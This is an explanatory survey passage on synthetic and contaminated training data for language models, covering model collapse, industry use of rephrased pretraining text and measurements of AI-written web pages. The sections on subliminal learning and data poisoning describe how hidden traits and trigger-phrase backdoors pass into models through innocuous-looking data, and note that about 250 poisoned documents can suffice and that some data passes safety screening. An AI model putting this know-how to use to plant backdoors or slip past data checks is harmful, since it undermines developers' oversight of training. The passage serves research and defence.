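Their example is a rare item that makes up 1/n of the population, where n is the number of examples per round. If the first round doesn't contain the item, the first model has to guess its label and may be wrong. Each time the item appears later, it gets the wrong label with probability α and otherwise the right one. The learner follows the majority, so it corrects the mistake only if the right labels come to outnumber the wrong ones.

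If α is above one half, the correct labels may never catch up. The difference between the two counts is a random walk, and the probability that the wrong labels stay ahead forever is 2α − 1. That is 20% if the model supplies 60% of the labels and 50% if it supplies 75%. More rounds of data don't correct the mistake, because the model keeps adding labels that repeat it.

Amin and colleagues then gave two methods that succeed for any α below 1. The simpler one occasionally releases a model that guesses at random, and learns only from the rounds that follow. The synthetic labels in those rounds are noise with no systematic error, so the true rule can still be learned. The expected error falls slowly, roughly as t^(−1/4) after t rounds, and users would sometimes get a useless model.

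The second method requires the developers to still have the previous model. A label that differs from that model's prediction must have come from the true rule, but the origin of a matching label remains unknown. The learner can use the disagreements to work out where the previous model was wrong, and the error falls roughly in proportion to t^(−1/2).

These results are evidence against the claim that every item needs a record of its origin. But the second method replaces those records with precise knowledge of the source, because developers must know exactly which model produced the synthetic labels and be able to run it again. They must also know or estimate α, and the true rule must be error-free. A web crawl contains the output of many models, some of which only the companies that own them can run, and human authors often disagree.

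### Traits that pass through numbers

A better verifier or training method could in principle find the defects discussed so far. Other defects leave no sign that a reader would recognise. These are not model collapse, since rare cases need not disappear and test loss may not rise, but they affect whether checking the content can replace knowing its origin.

Cloud and colleagues described one such case in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, for example, and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. Then they fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same base model, on the remaining lists and ask it for its favourite animal. The lists don't mention cats,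 but the student may now name cats much more often than before.

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the format filter removed 23% to 38% of the number data, and each student trained on 10,000 of the remaining examples. The effect was reliable for OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and appeared for some animals with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. In Nief and colleagues' tests, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers before training on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers. That share rose to as much as 50.4% when the team trained and tested the model with its default system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation), and to as much as 97.9% when the prompt called it ChatGPT.

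Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains how this can happen. Suppose the teacher and the student start from the same parameters, and training has moved the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ. On any given input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J describes how sensitive the outputs are to each parameter. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its own parameters move by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's is

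Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²,

which cannot be negative. The student therefore moves in the teacher's direction, or at least not away from it, whatever the inputs are about. Imitating the teacher on numbers can bring it closer to the teacher on animals too.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem covers only the first step near the shared starting point and does not guarantee that later steps stay aligned. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) measured the alignment over a whole training run with a small network for handwritten digits. The student imitated only the teacher outputs that did not stand for any digit. The alignment stayed weakly positive throughout and contributed to the transfer. A proposed countermeasure weakened the alignment but did not stop the student from acquiring the trait.

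### How far does the effect reach?

Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues call it an artifact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's parameters. In their tests, the effect was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on using the same system prompt in training and testing. The model that named wolves in 50.4% of answers with its training prompt did so in 12.9% without it.

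In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find transfer with full fine-tuning in a model with 160 million parameters. They also tested whether teacher and student need the same starting point, as *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unmodified model. The table shows how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control, and how much the probability of naming the animal typically rose in those runs.

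| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect can occur without a shared starting point, but it is then usually small. The risk is therefore greatest when the model that generated the synthetic data shares a base with the model being trained. Curators would need a record of the generating model and its base to see this, because the numbers themselves don't show it.

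Tang and colleagues also tested what carried the signal by replacing every number in the teacher's output with a random draw that preserved only how often the teacher used each number. In the 160-million-parameter models, 40% to 92% of the transfer survived, but only 5% to 36% did in larger ones. A curator might detect such a shift in number frequencies by comparing the data statistically with an unmodified model's output, but only if they knew which model to use.

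In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) extended the experiment to ten generations, making it similar to the training loops in research on collapse. They taught copies of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls, had them continue number lists, and trained a fresh copy on the resulting numbers. Each new model then produced the numbers for the next. The first models mentioned owls in every answer to questions about animals. The rate fell to 55.6% after one round of training on numbers and to 21.1% by the tenth generation. The unmodified model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

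When the team removed the default system prompt, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls. But their internal activity was still shifted toward the owl-loving teachers on every prompt. A test of the model's behaviour could therefore miss the trait, just as a check of its training data would. The team chose two of the three chains because their teachers produced unusually large amounts of usable data, so these rates don't describe a typical chain.

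There is evidence that training data can hide worse things than a harmless preference for owls. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that data can pass a safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

### A few hundred documents

Human-made data can also contain hidden defects, because an attacker can add documents that teach a model unwanted behaviour. This is called data poisoning. A common goal is a backdoor, which triggers the behaviour only when a certain phrase appears in the prompt. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, so larger datasets would be safer.

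Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by pretraining 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. A successful attack makes the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appears in its input.

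One hundred documents were too few to create a backdoor, but 250 worked for every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data. According to the formula for mixtures, such a small share would have no measurable effect on average error. A backdoor does harm only when its trigger appears, so average error on ordinary text does not reveal it.

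The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the team trained a model to switch from English to German and when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. But Clarke and colleagues (November 2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, found that clean data can also make poisoned data more effective.

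The experiment shows how few poisoned documents a filter has to miss for an attack to work. If a filter caught 99% of them, an attacker would need about 25,000 documents to get 250 through, however large the dataset was. The experiment does not show that poison gets past content checks. Souly and colleagues did not try to disguise the documents, and an ordinary quality filter would probably remove pages of random gibberish.

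Labeling documents as human-written doesn't protect against poisoning, since people can write poisoned documents as easily as models can. A full provenance record wouldn't identify the first poisoned document either. But once a curator had found it, they could use a record of authors, sites and dates to find other documents from the same source and remove them before the next training run.

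## What do experiments with deliberately made synthetic data show?

Developers who generate their own training text know which model wrote each item, when, and often from which source document, information that curators of web text usually lack. They now deliberately add this synthetic text to pretraining, in some cases trillions of tokens of it. If text did harm simply because a model wrote it, their models should be getting worse, so their results are the main practical test of whether source matters more than volume.

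### From a web page to new training text

Most of this text comes from rephrasing, in which a model rewrites existing documents. The procedure has five steps:

1. The developer chooses a source document, such as a web page or an encyclopaedia article.
2. A prompt tells the generating model what to do with it, for example to rewrite it in clear English or turn it into questions and answers.
3. The model writes the new version.
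4. A filter removes failed output, such as versions that have drifted from the source.
5. The developer mixes what is left with human text and trains a new model on the mixture.

*Kimi K2* (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot AI's report on its trillion-parameter model, describes a method for rewriting long texts. Models often lose information when they rewrite a long text in one go, so Moonshot's software splits the text into pieces, has a model rewrite them in order, and joins the results. It then compares the meaning of each new passage with its source.

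Moonshot also tested whether rephrasing is better than repetition. The team trained an early version of the model on encyclopaedia text in three ways and then asked it short factual questions. The model answered 23.8% correctly after ten passes over the original text, 27.4% after ten passes over a single rephrasing, and 28.9% after one pass over each of ten different rephrasings. It met the same facts about ten times in each case, so the gain came from the rephrasing.

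Rephrasing can also lose material. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), rephrased documents average 708 tokens, while web documents in the source collection average 1,243. The researchers keep the originals in training by drawing a set fraction of each batch from human documents alone and the rest from a mix of the same documents and the rephrasings.

Developers can also generate text without a source document by giving the model a topic or a few keywords and asking for, say, a textbook chapter. The facts then come from what the model has learned, so its errors and gaps pass into the new text. Rephrased text should have a smaller quality gap because a person supplied the content.

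### More than a thousand models

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods directly. The team trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. The human text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and was not filtered for quality. Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, produced three kinds of synthetic text: web pages rewritten in an encyclopaedic style, web pages rewritten as questions and answers, and textbooks written only from keywords and outlines. The team measured test loss on Wikipedia articles and 14 other kinds of English text.

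The table compares models with 1 billion parameters with models trained on the same amount of human web text alone.

| Synthetic text | 100% synthetic | 67% synthetic | 33% synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedic rephrasing | About the same | Better | Better |
| Question-and-answer rephrasing | About the same | Better | Better |
| Textbooks | Much worse | Worse | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

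The same model wrote all three kinds of text, and the synthetic share is the same within each column, so the differences between rows come from how the text was made. This is good evidence for the argument's first claim, that the quality gap does more harm than the synthetic share.

Models trained on large amounts of data reached a given test loss five to ten times faster when one third of the data was rephrased text than when all of it was human web text. Kang and colleagues put the best share of rephrased text at about 30%. This figure is approximate because their finer search tested 20% and 50% but nothing in between. The best share of synthetic textbooks was often below 5% in small runs and rose in larger ones.

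The team concludes that rephrased text showed no sign of collapse and that textbooks showed the pattern collapse theory predicts. The conclusion about textbooks is only partly right, because they raised test loss mostly when there was little training data. The formula for mixtures predicts the opposite, that synthetic data will help most while data are scarce and hold the model back later.

The formula gives a penalty for any synthetic share above zero, but it assumes that the human training data match the test data, and unfiltered web pages don't match encyclopaedia articles or books. Suppose instead that both sources have a gap of c² from the test data, with unrelated errors. The plateau is then (p₁² + p₂²)c², where p₁ and p₂ are the human and synthetic shares. With one third synthetic data, it is 5/9 of c², lower than with either source alone. Mixing two flawed sources can therefore help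 if their flaws differ, which may partly explain why Kang's mixtures succeeded despite the formula's penalty. The gain would probably be smaller against a carefully filtered human dataset.

Using a larger model to generate the data did not help much. Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters rephrased the same pages. The 8-billion-parameter model's text was better for training than the smallest model's, but the largest model's text was no better, and its encyclopaedic rephrasings were consistently worse. In the translation experiment by Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, better translators produced better training data. A likely reason for the difference is that a rephraser is given the content and needs to supply only the wording.

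Kang and colleagues also found that synthetic text covered slightly fewer distinct tokens than Common Crawl did. Tokens that were common in the tests but rare in training, such as the Danish word "hvor", raised the loss, and no training set covered all of these tokens. Rephrased text still lowered the average loss.

### Is there a safe share?

Du, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, looked for a limit on the share of synthetic data that developers could follow. They fine-tuned open language models from the Pythia family, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Each model first learned a task from human examples and then wrote new examples itself. The team mixed these, unfiltered, with the human examples at synthetic shares from 0% to 50% and trained the model again. The table gives scores for the 6.9-billion-parameter model after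 one round.

| Task | 0% synthetic | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 68.2 | 67.3 | 65.1 | 60.3 |
| Common sense | 58.3 | 57.1 | 54.2 | 49.1 |
| Factual questions | 36.7 | 35.4 | 32.1 | 26.8 |
| School mathematics | 24.1 | 22.8 | 19.3 | 14.2 |
| Programming | 18.9 | 17.6 | 14.7 | 10.4 |

Du and colleagues conclude that performance is stable up to 20% synthetic data and falls faster beyond 30%. They call a share safe if the model loses less than 10% of its original score. By that standard, the limit was about 15% for the smallest model, 18% at 1.4 billion parameters, 23% at 6.9 billion and 27% at 12 billion.

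The 6.9-billion-parameter model solved only 24% of the mathematics test problems, so many of the solutions it wrote for training were probably wrong, and they were not filtered out. The share of human examples also fell as the synthetic share rose, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Neither limit applies to the rephrased text used in pretraining.

The numbers are also inconsistent. The team's formula for the safe share gives about 11% for the smallest model and 16% for the largest, far below the limits it is supposed to summarise. The mathematics score at 30% is 19.3 in one table and 23.8 in another, for what should be the same round of training. The discrepancy affects the team's advice to watch a model's calibration, meaning how well its confidence matches its accuracy, as an early warning. Calibration worsens before accuracy falls only if 23.8 is right, because at 19.3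 accuracy had already fallen.

The study is still useful as a contrast. At the same shares of synthetic data in the training mix, a model that trains on its own unchecked answers gets worse, while models that train on rephrased web pages improve.

### Changing the source and the generator separately

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, ran the most systematic comparison so far. They generated more than a trillion tokens and changed the prompt, the generating model, the source documents and the accompanying human text one at a time. In each test they trained a model, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, on 21 billion tokens, half of them synthetic by default. They scored it on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reading, reasoning and mathematics.

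Prompts that turned web pages into mathematics problems, tables, lists of questions or tutorials worked best. Models trained on the resulting mixtures scored between 14.3 and 15.3 points on average, compared with 13.8 for DCLM, the best human web dataset in the study. Most prompts that only reworded a page led to lower scores than DCLM.

The next table shows the results when the team varied the source pages and the human half of the mixture separately, using the tutorial prompt throughout. They defined quality by an automatic score for educational value.

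| Synthetic half | Human half: high-quality pages | Human half: low-quality pages |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased high-quality pages | 14.30 | 13.61 |
| Rephrased low-quality pages | 12.99 | 9.63 |
| None (human pages only) | 11.82 | 8.83 |

Every mixture has the same total size, and the first two rows have the same synthetic share, yet their scores range from 9.63 to 14.30. The range comes from the combination of which pages the model rephrased and which pages made up the human half. Rephrasing poor pages lowered the score by 1.3 points when the human half contained good pages and by 4 points when it contained poor ones. Good human text therefore reduces the harm from poor sources for the synthetic text but does not remove it.

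Training on synthetic text alone was worse than mixing it with other text for all four of the best prompts, though the difference was only 0.1 points for the mathematics prompt. The loss was mainly in everyday common sense. Even in mixtures, the synthetic formats did worse than DCLM on HellaSwag, which tests how ordinary situations continue, and PIQA, which tests how to carry out practical tasks. The table format, for example, scored 7.66 on HellaSwag, compared with 9.25 for DCLM. The average score hid this loss because reading comprehension improved greatly. Niklaus and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain may come from synthetic text resembling the format of the benchmarks.

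That may also explain why they found a higher best synthetic share than Kang and colleagues. Every share from 10% to 90% beat DCLM, and scores peaked between 60% and 80%. Kang's team measured loss on varied human text, which penalises a model for learning an unusual style, while benchmarks test how well it answers questions. The two teams also used different prompts and source pages. There is therefore no single best synthetic share, even for rephrasing.

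The two teams largely agree on generator size. Niklaus and colleagues tried generators from Google's Gemma 3 family, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The smallest was too weak, but going beyond 1 billion parameters brought no consistent gain, even when the model being trained had 6.2 billion.

The family of the model that generated the data mattered more than the model's size. Given the mathematics prompt, Qwen 3, from Alibaba, followed the instructions in all 1,000 outputs examined, while SmolLM2, an open model from Hugging Face, wrote a complete solution in only 68%. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's text performed better. The researchers attribute this to "template collapse" in the Qwen text, where 7,619 of 10,000 outputs in a larger sample began with the word "Problem". A filter that checked only for complete solutions would have kept more of Qwen 3's text. A curator who knew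 which model had written the text could at least look for that model's typical patterns.

### A model trained on 58,698 articles

Of these experiments, *It's All Training* (2026), from the company PleIAs and several universities, comes closest to testing what a model fails to learn when its sources are narrow, though none tests this directly. The researchers built a synthetic dataset called SYNTH from 58,698 Wikipedia articles and trained models on it alone. For each passage, one model wrote roughly 100 different questions, and another wrote answers based on the passage and a related passage. The dataset came to almost 80 billion tokens.

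To test what the models knew, the researchers asked them, "What do you know about [subject]?" and had another model check each statement in the answer against Wikipedia. They compared their largest model with OLMoE, which has a similar number of active parameters but was trained on about a hundred times as many tokens, mostly from the web. Precision here means the share of correct statements among those that Wikipedia confirms or contradicts.

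| | SYNTH model | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Precision on subjects in the source articles | 82% | 83% |
| Precision on other subjects | 62% | 81% |
| Declined to answer on other subjects | 67% | 7% |

On subjects in the source articles, the SYNTH model also had a higher share of statements confirmed by Wikipedia, 46% compared with 33% for OLMoE. A small, well-chosen source was therefore more useful than a hundred times the volume of data, but only for the subjects it covered. On other subjects the model mostly declined to answer, partly because the researchers had included refusals and corrections in the training data. When it did answer, more than a third of its checkable statements were wrong.

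This is the cut-off that *A Tale of Tails* predicts. Writing a hundred questions about each passage increases the number of tokens a hundredfold or more but adds no new subjects. The researchers call the source articles a hard ceiling on the model's knowledge. They also note that they chose the articles from the viewpoint of English-language Wikipedia, although about a fifth of the dataset is in other languages.

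Results for the same dataset depend heavily on the test. In the PleIAs experiments, a model trained on SYNTH beat models trained on encyclopaedia articles and educational documents by 11 to 17 points. In Niklaus and colleagues' comparison, SYNTH scored 10.0, below both DCLM (13.8) and educational web pages (11.8). The benchmarks and the amount of training differed, so neither ranking shows whether SYNTH is better than human text in general.

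### What developers disclose

In practice, developers vary widely in how much synthetic data they use. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model by the Allen Institute for AI, is at the low end. It describes the main pretraining set of 5.9 trillion tokens as "natural data", including web pages, scientific PDFs and code. The developers add synthetic data in a later stage of 100 billion tokens, called midtraining, alongside the best of the earlier data. Even if that stage were entirely synthetic, it would be less than 2% of the total. "Natural" here means that the developers did not generate the text on purpose, but web pages can still contain unlabelled model output.

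*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes one of the largest documented uses of synthetic training data. The data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Trinity Large, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web pages. Arcee trained the model on 17 trillion tokens sampled from a mix of 20 trillion. If all the synthetic text went into the mix once, it made up about 40% of the mix.

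*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), by the chip maker NVIDIA, gives more detail about where its data came from. The company pretrained the model on 25 trillion tokens. It used one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, for all the rephrasing of web pages. That model produced 2.1 trillion new tokens from the second-best grade of pages in 110 Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to 2025. Larger Qwen models wrote science questions and code, and NVIDIA ran rewritten Python files through programs that check for errors.

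This text varies in how closely it follows its source. For one set of 4.3 million science questions, a Qwen model wrote each question inspired by a human-written document, then answered it without seeing the document. A record that listed only the human source would make the answers look better grounded than they are.

Two of NVIDIA's corrections show how records of where data came from can help developers fix it. After training had begun, the company found that its quality filter was giving high scores to uninformative translated pages, such as advertisements and everyday conversations. Because it knew which pages it had translated, it could filter them again and remove about 10.6% of the tokens before publishing the dataset, though the model had already been training on the unfiltered version. NVIDIA also noticed that some teacher models' answers in the fine-tuning data sided with particular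 political groups or promoted nationalist narratives, and it deleted items containing phrases such as "our values". A list of phrases catches only what its makers expect, but a record of which teacher model wrote each item would help developers find other items to check.

Other reports give less detail. Moonshot says it rephrased each large collection at most twice, but its description of the data omits the name of the rewriting model and the share of the data that is synthetic. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) covers a model that the South Korean company SKT trained on 8.2 trillion tokens, and attributes the new synthetic data to "stronger open-source models alongside in-house models".

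*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) gives the best account of the synthetic data in a training mix. A table lists each synthetic component by name, with its size, its share of the mix and the number of times the model trained on it. NVIDIA's synthetic code, specialised texts and instruction examples alone make up about 16% of the mix. The model trained on the specialised texts five times, so a count of unique tokens would understate their influence.

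### One supplier, many models

That German-English model is one of several built on NVIDIA's data. SKT used NVIDIA's web and code collections for A.X K2. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, with about 70% of the training data coming from NVIDIA's releases. Those releases include filtered human pages and code as well as synthetic text, so the synthetic share is lower than 70%.

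Sharing a well-documented source saves each team from repeating the work, and a correction by the supplier can reach everyone who downloads the new version. Sharing can also spread one generator's patterns to many models at once. If Qwen's rephrasings repeat the same openings, as Niklaus and colleagues found for a smaller Qwen model, models trained on them may become more alike. A developer who used three such models to generate a varied dataset would then get less variety than they might expect from three different models.

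The licence terms of the models that generate synthetic data can also apply to models trained on it. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that its developers used an NVIDIA set of instruction examples written by Qwen and DeepSeek models. Anyone who publishes a model trained on that set has to follow the licence terms of both generators. A developer without a record of which models wrote the examples would not know which terms applied.

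### Does the success of synthetic data refute the fear of collapse?

These experiments refute the simplest version of the model collapse claim, that any text written by a model harms the next model trained on it. In Kang's and Niklaus's experiments, mixtures with a third, a half or more synthetic text outperformed human web text. Developers would also be unlikely to pay for trillions of synthetic tokens if their own tests showed that the tokens made models worse.

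But in the successful experiments, unlike in accidental contamination, the developers know the generator, choose the source documents, filter the output and keep human text in the mixture, all together. Where researchers separated these conditions, grounding the synthetic text in a source document and the choice of human text made a large difference, while the size of the generator made little difference. The experiments are therefore as much evidence for controlling where data comes from as for using synthetic data. They are weaker evidence about the effect of a crawled page whose author, generator and source are all unknown.

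The experiments also don't show that every item needs its own record. Niklaus and colleagues got better results than with human pages alone by rephrasing low-quality pages in bulk, without tracing who had written them. A record for each dataset, listing its generator, prompt and source collection, would be enough to repeat their experiment.

The long-run effects are much less certain. Kang and Niklaus trained only one generation of models on synthetic text. Du and colleagues continued for three rounds with some mixtures. With a mixture that was 30% synthetic, their 6.9-billion-parameter model's accuracy in mathematics fell in every round, from 24.1% to 18.9%.

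Developers already train models on synthetic data over more than one generation. Niklaus and colleagues count Qwen3 among the models pretrained on hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens. NVIDIA then used Qwen3 to rephrase web pages, and Motif 3 and A.X K2 trained on the result, so both are at least the third model in a chain. This chain is much safer than the loop in the *Nature* paper because each rephrasing starts from a web page and human text stays in the mixture, much as in the loops that accumulate data. But web pages from 2025 may themselves contain model output, and average benchmark scores would not reveal a slow loss of rare facts or styles. Researchers could test for this loss directly by having each new model rephrase the same human-written pages to train its successor, then asking every generation about the rarest facts in those pages.

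## Are the web's human sources being diluted or lost?

Rephrasing requires human text, as does any training loop that keeps its original data. Most of that text comes from the web, where the supply can deteriorate in two ways. Model output can dilute it, so that crawlers find the same human pages among more and more synthetic ones. Human sources can also shrink, change in character or block crawlers. Curators can try to filter out synthetic pages, but filtering can't replace human text that was never written.

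### How much of the web is synthetic?

The broadest sample comes from the Pew Research Center, a US research organisation. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 English-language pages at random from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. They ran all 490,000 pages through a detector, a classifier that estimates whether a model wrote a text. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed signs that AI had written or substantially edited them. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%.

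The detector also flags some human-written pages. The 2021 samples show roughly how many, because very few people were publishing text from language models then, so nearly everything it flagged in those samples was a false alarm.

| Domain | Flagged, first half of 2021 | Flagged, first half of 2026 | Pages tested in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 1.1% | 9.4% | 41,116 |
| .org | 0.8% | 4.6% | 6,363 |
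| .edu | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1,571 |
| .gov | 0.4% | 0.8% | 669 |

Subtracting the expected false alarms leaves about 8% of .com pages flagged as AI text. The .gov figure for 2026 comes from about five flagged pages, and about three of those would be false alarms at the 2021 rate. US government pages therefore look almost free of AI text, but the sample is too small to show whether the share of AI text has grown at all. The subtraction assumes that the detector's false-alarm rate hasn't changed since 2021, but it may have risen if people who read a lot of chatbot prose have begun to write like it.

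The detector's verdicts on individual pages are much less certain than the totals. Pew Research Center checked 62,370 pages with a second, commercial detector from the company that made the first, and the two agreed on 96% of them. But because most pages are human-written, two detectors that flagged pages at random at the same rates would have agreed on about 90%.

The 35% figure needs more caution, because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date and those pages are not a random subset. Assuming they are typical, the 10% and 35% figures would be consistent if about a quarter of the crawl dated from after ChatGPT's release and the rest were older text still online. A developer who trains on the whole crawl would then be close to the "accumulate" loop, in which old human data stay in the mix. A developer who adds only the newest pages would get a synthetic share three and a half times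 as high. Because the mixture formula squares that share, the penalty would be about twelve times as large for the same quality gap.

### Why the estimates run from 10% to 50%

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) report that their detector classed about 35% of new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025, up from practically none before ChatGPT. They drew monthly samples from the Internet Archive, which stores dated copies of web pages, covering August 2022 to May 2025. From each site they took the oldest stored copy of one page and tested its longest paragraph if it had at least 100 words. They dated each page by when the archive first copied it, so some pages may be older than they look, which would make the estimate too low.

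Graphite, a firm that helps companies attract visitors through search engines, found a higher share. Its study, *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, used 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl dated from January 2020 to March 2026. Graphite averaged the verdicts of three detectors and estimated that AI had written most of the text in 36% of new articles a year after ChatGPT's release, 48% after two years and 49.9% in early 2026.

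| Study | Pages counted | What counts as AI text | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages in the July 2026 crawl | Written or substantially edited by AI | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Pages in that crawl dated after ChatGPT's release | The same | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Sites first archived around mid-2025 | AI-generated or AI-assisted | 35% |
| Graphite | Articles published in early 2026 | Mostly AI-generated | 50% |

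Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports* attributes most of the gap to differences in the samples. Pew's sample includes forums, homepages and category pages, where people have little reason to generate text with AI, while Graphite's contains only articles. This explanation is convincing because Graphite found the highest share even though it used a stricter definition than Pew, counting a text only if most of it came from AI.

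Two of the studies arrived at 35%, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. They cover different periods and different kinds of pages, and both used detectors from the company Pangram, so they may share its errors. Graphite also used Pangram as one of its three detectors.

All these figures cover only the part of the web that crawlers can reach. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) notes that many paywalled sites block Common Crawl, so the counts leave out their human-written articles. The article also cites a 2022 report from Europol, the EU's police agency, which estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, far more than any of the measurements show.

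Graphite's estimate of the AI-generated share of new articles has stayed close to one half since early 2025. The firm suspects that publishers found AI articles did badly in search results. The plateau could also reflect AI text that is harder to detect, though in Graphite's tests each detector missed, on average, fewer than 2% of articles from three recent models. The firm did not test AI drafts that people had edited. Pew's share for .com pages rose from 6.6% to 9.4% between late 2025 and early 2026. The two trends are compatible, because if half of all new articles are synthetic each year, the synthetic share of the whole archive keeps growing towards one half.

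### Which of the feared effects have appeared?

Dolezal and colleagues also tested six common fears about what AI text does to the web. For each fear they chose a measure, calculated it for every monthly sample, and correlated it with the amount of AI text in that sample.

| Fear | Measure | Correlation with AI text | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas become more alike | Similarity in meaning between pages | 0.47 | Yes |
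| Writing becomes artificially cheerful | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | Yes |
| Factual errors increase | Share of checked claims that evidence refutes | −0.19 | No |
| Pages link less to other sources | Outgoing links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | No |
| Text becomes padded | How far software can compress it | −0.02 | No |
| Styles become uniform | Shared three-character sequences | 0.24 | No |

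A direct comparison between pages supports the two positive results. AI pages were 33% more similar in meaning to one another than the other pages were to each other, and their average score for positive tone was about twice as high. The correlations alone would be weak evidence, because there are only 33 monthly samples and anything that rose steadily over those years would also correlate with AI text.

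The four negative results don't rule out the effects, because the study had so few samples that it could easily have missed a moderate one, and shared three-character sequences are a crude measure of style. Still, 83% of the US adults in the team's survey believed that distinct writing styles were disappearing, and the data so far give little support for that belief.

The loss of variety in meaning matters most for training. In the fine-tuning loops described earlier, variety of meaning usually outlasted variety of wording, but the web surprisingly shows the reverse. One possible reason is that publishers use AI mainly for a few kinds of commercial page. If so, the pages are similar because of their subjects, and a curator could correct for this by balancing topics. Dolezal and colleagues write that the 35% share turns model collapse into an empirical concern, but they did not train a model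 on their samples.

### A source that is drying up

Dilution describes the mix that a crawler finds. Whether a particular source will still be useful in five years depends on its stability, meaning whether it keeps producing human text, keeps its make-up and stays open to crawlers. (This is a looser sense than in Wu and colleagues' theorem.)

Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, has nearly failed the first test. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, reports these counts from the site's public database:

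| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

Counts for a single month vary between queries. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* gives 1,442 for July 2026, while Cornelißen's later query returned 1,175. The database also omits deleted questions, and moderators have had longer to delete old questions than new ones, so the real fall is probably steeper than the counts show.

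Chatbots explain only part of the decline. The monthly count had almost halved before ChatGPT appeared, and many users blame moderators who closed beginners' questions. Poleg adds in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that a moderators' strike in 2023 and later changes to the site's rules on AI content also affected the count. But the count fell by 84% in the two years after ChatGPT's release, far faster than before.

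The kinds of questions people asked also changed. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes a study of 9.3 million Stack Overflow questions from 2018 to 2023. In the months after ChatGPT's release, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, while questions that combined topics in a new way rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month. This early loss was fairly harmless for training, because the missing questions were mainly ones the archive already answered.

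The 3.9% rise in questions with new combinations has not lasted. It implies a base of about 43,000 such questions a month, but in September 2026 the site received 969 questions in total, fewer than the increase alone. Amir (2026), in *Research shows experts and contributors leaving online communities amidst silent 'knowledge reset'*, reports research that found expert contributors were leaving too.

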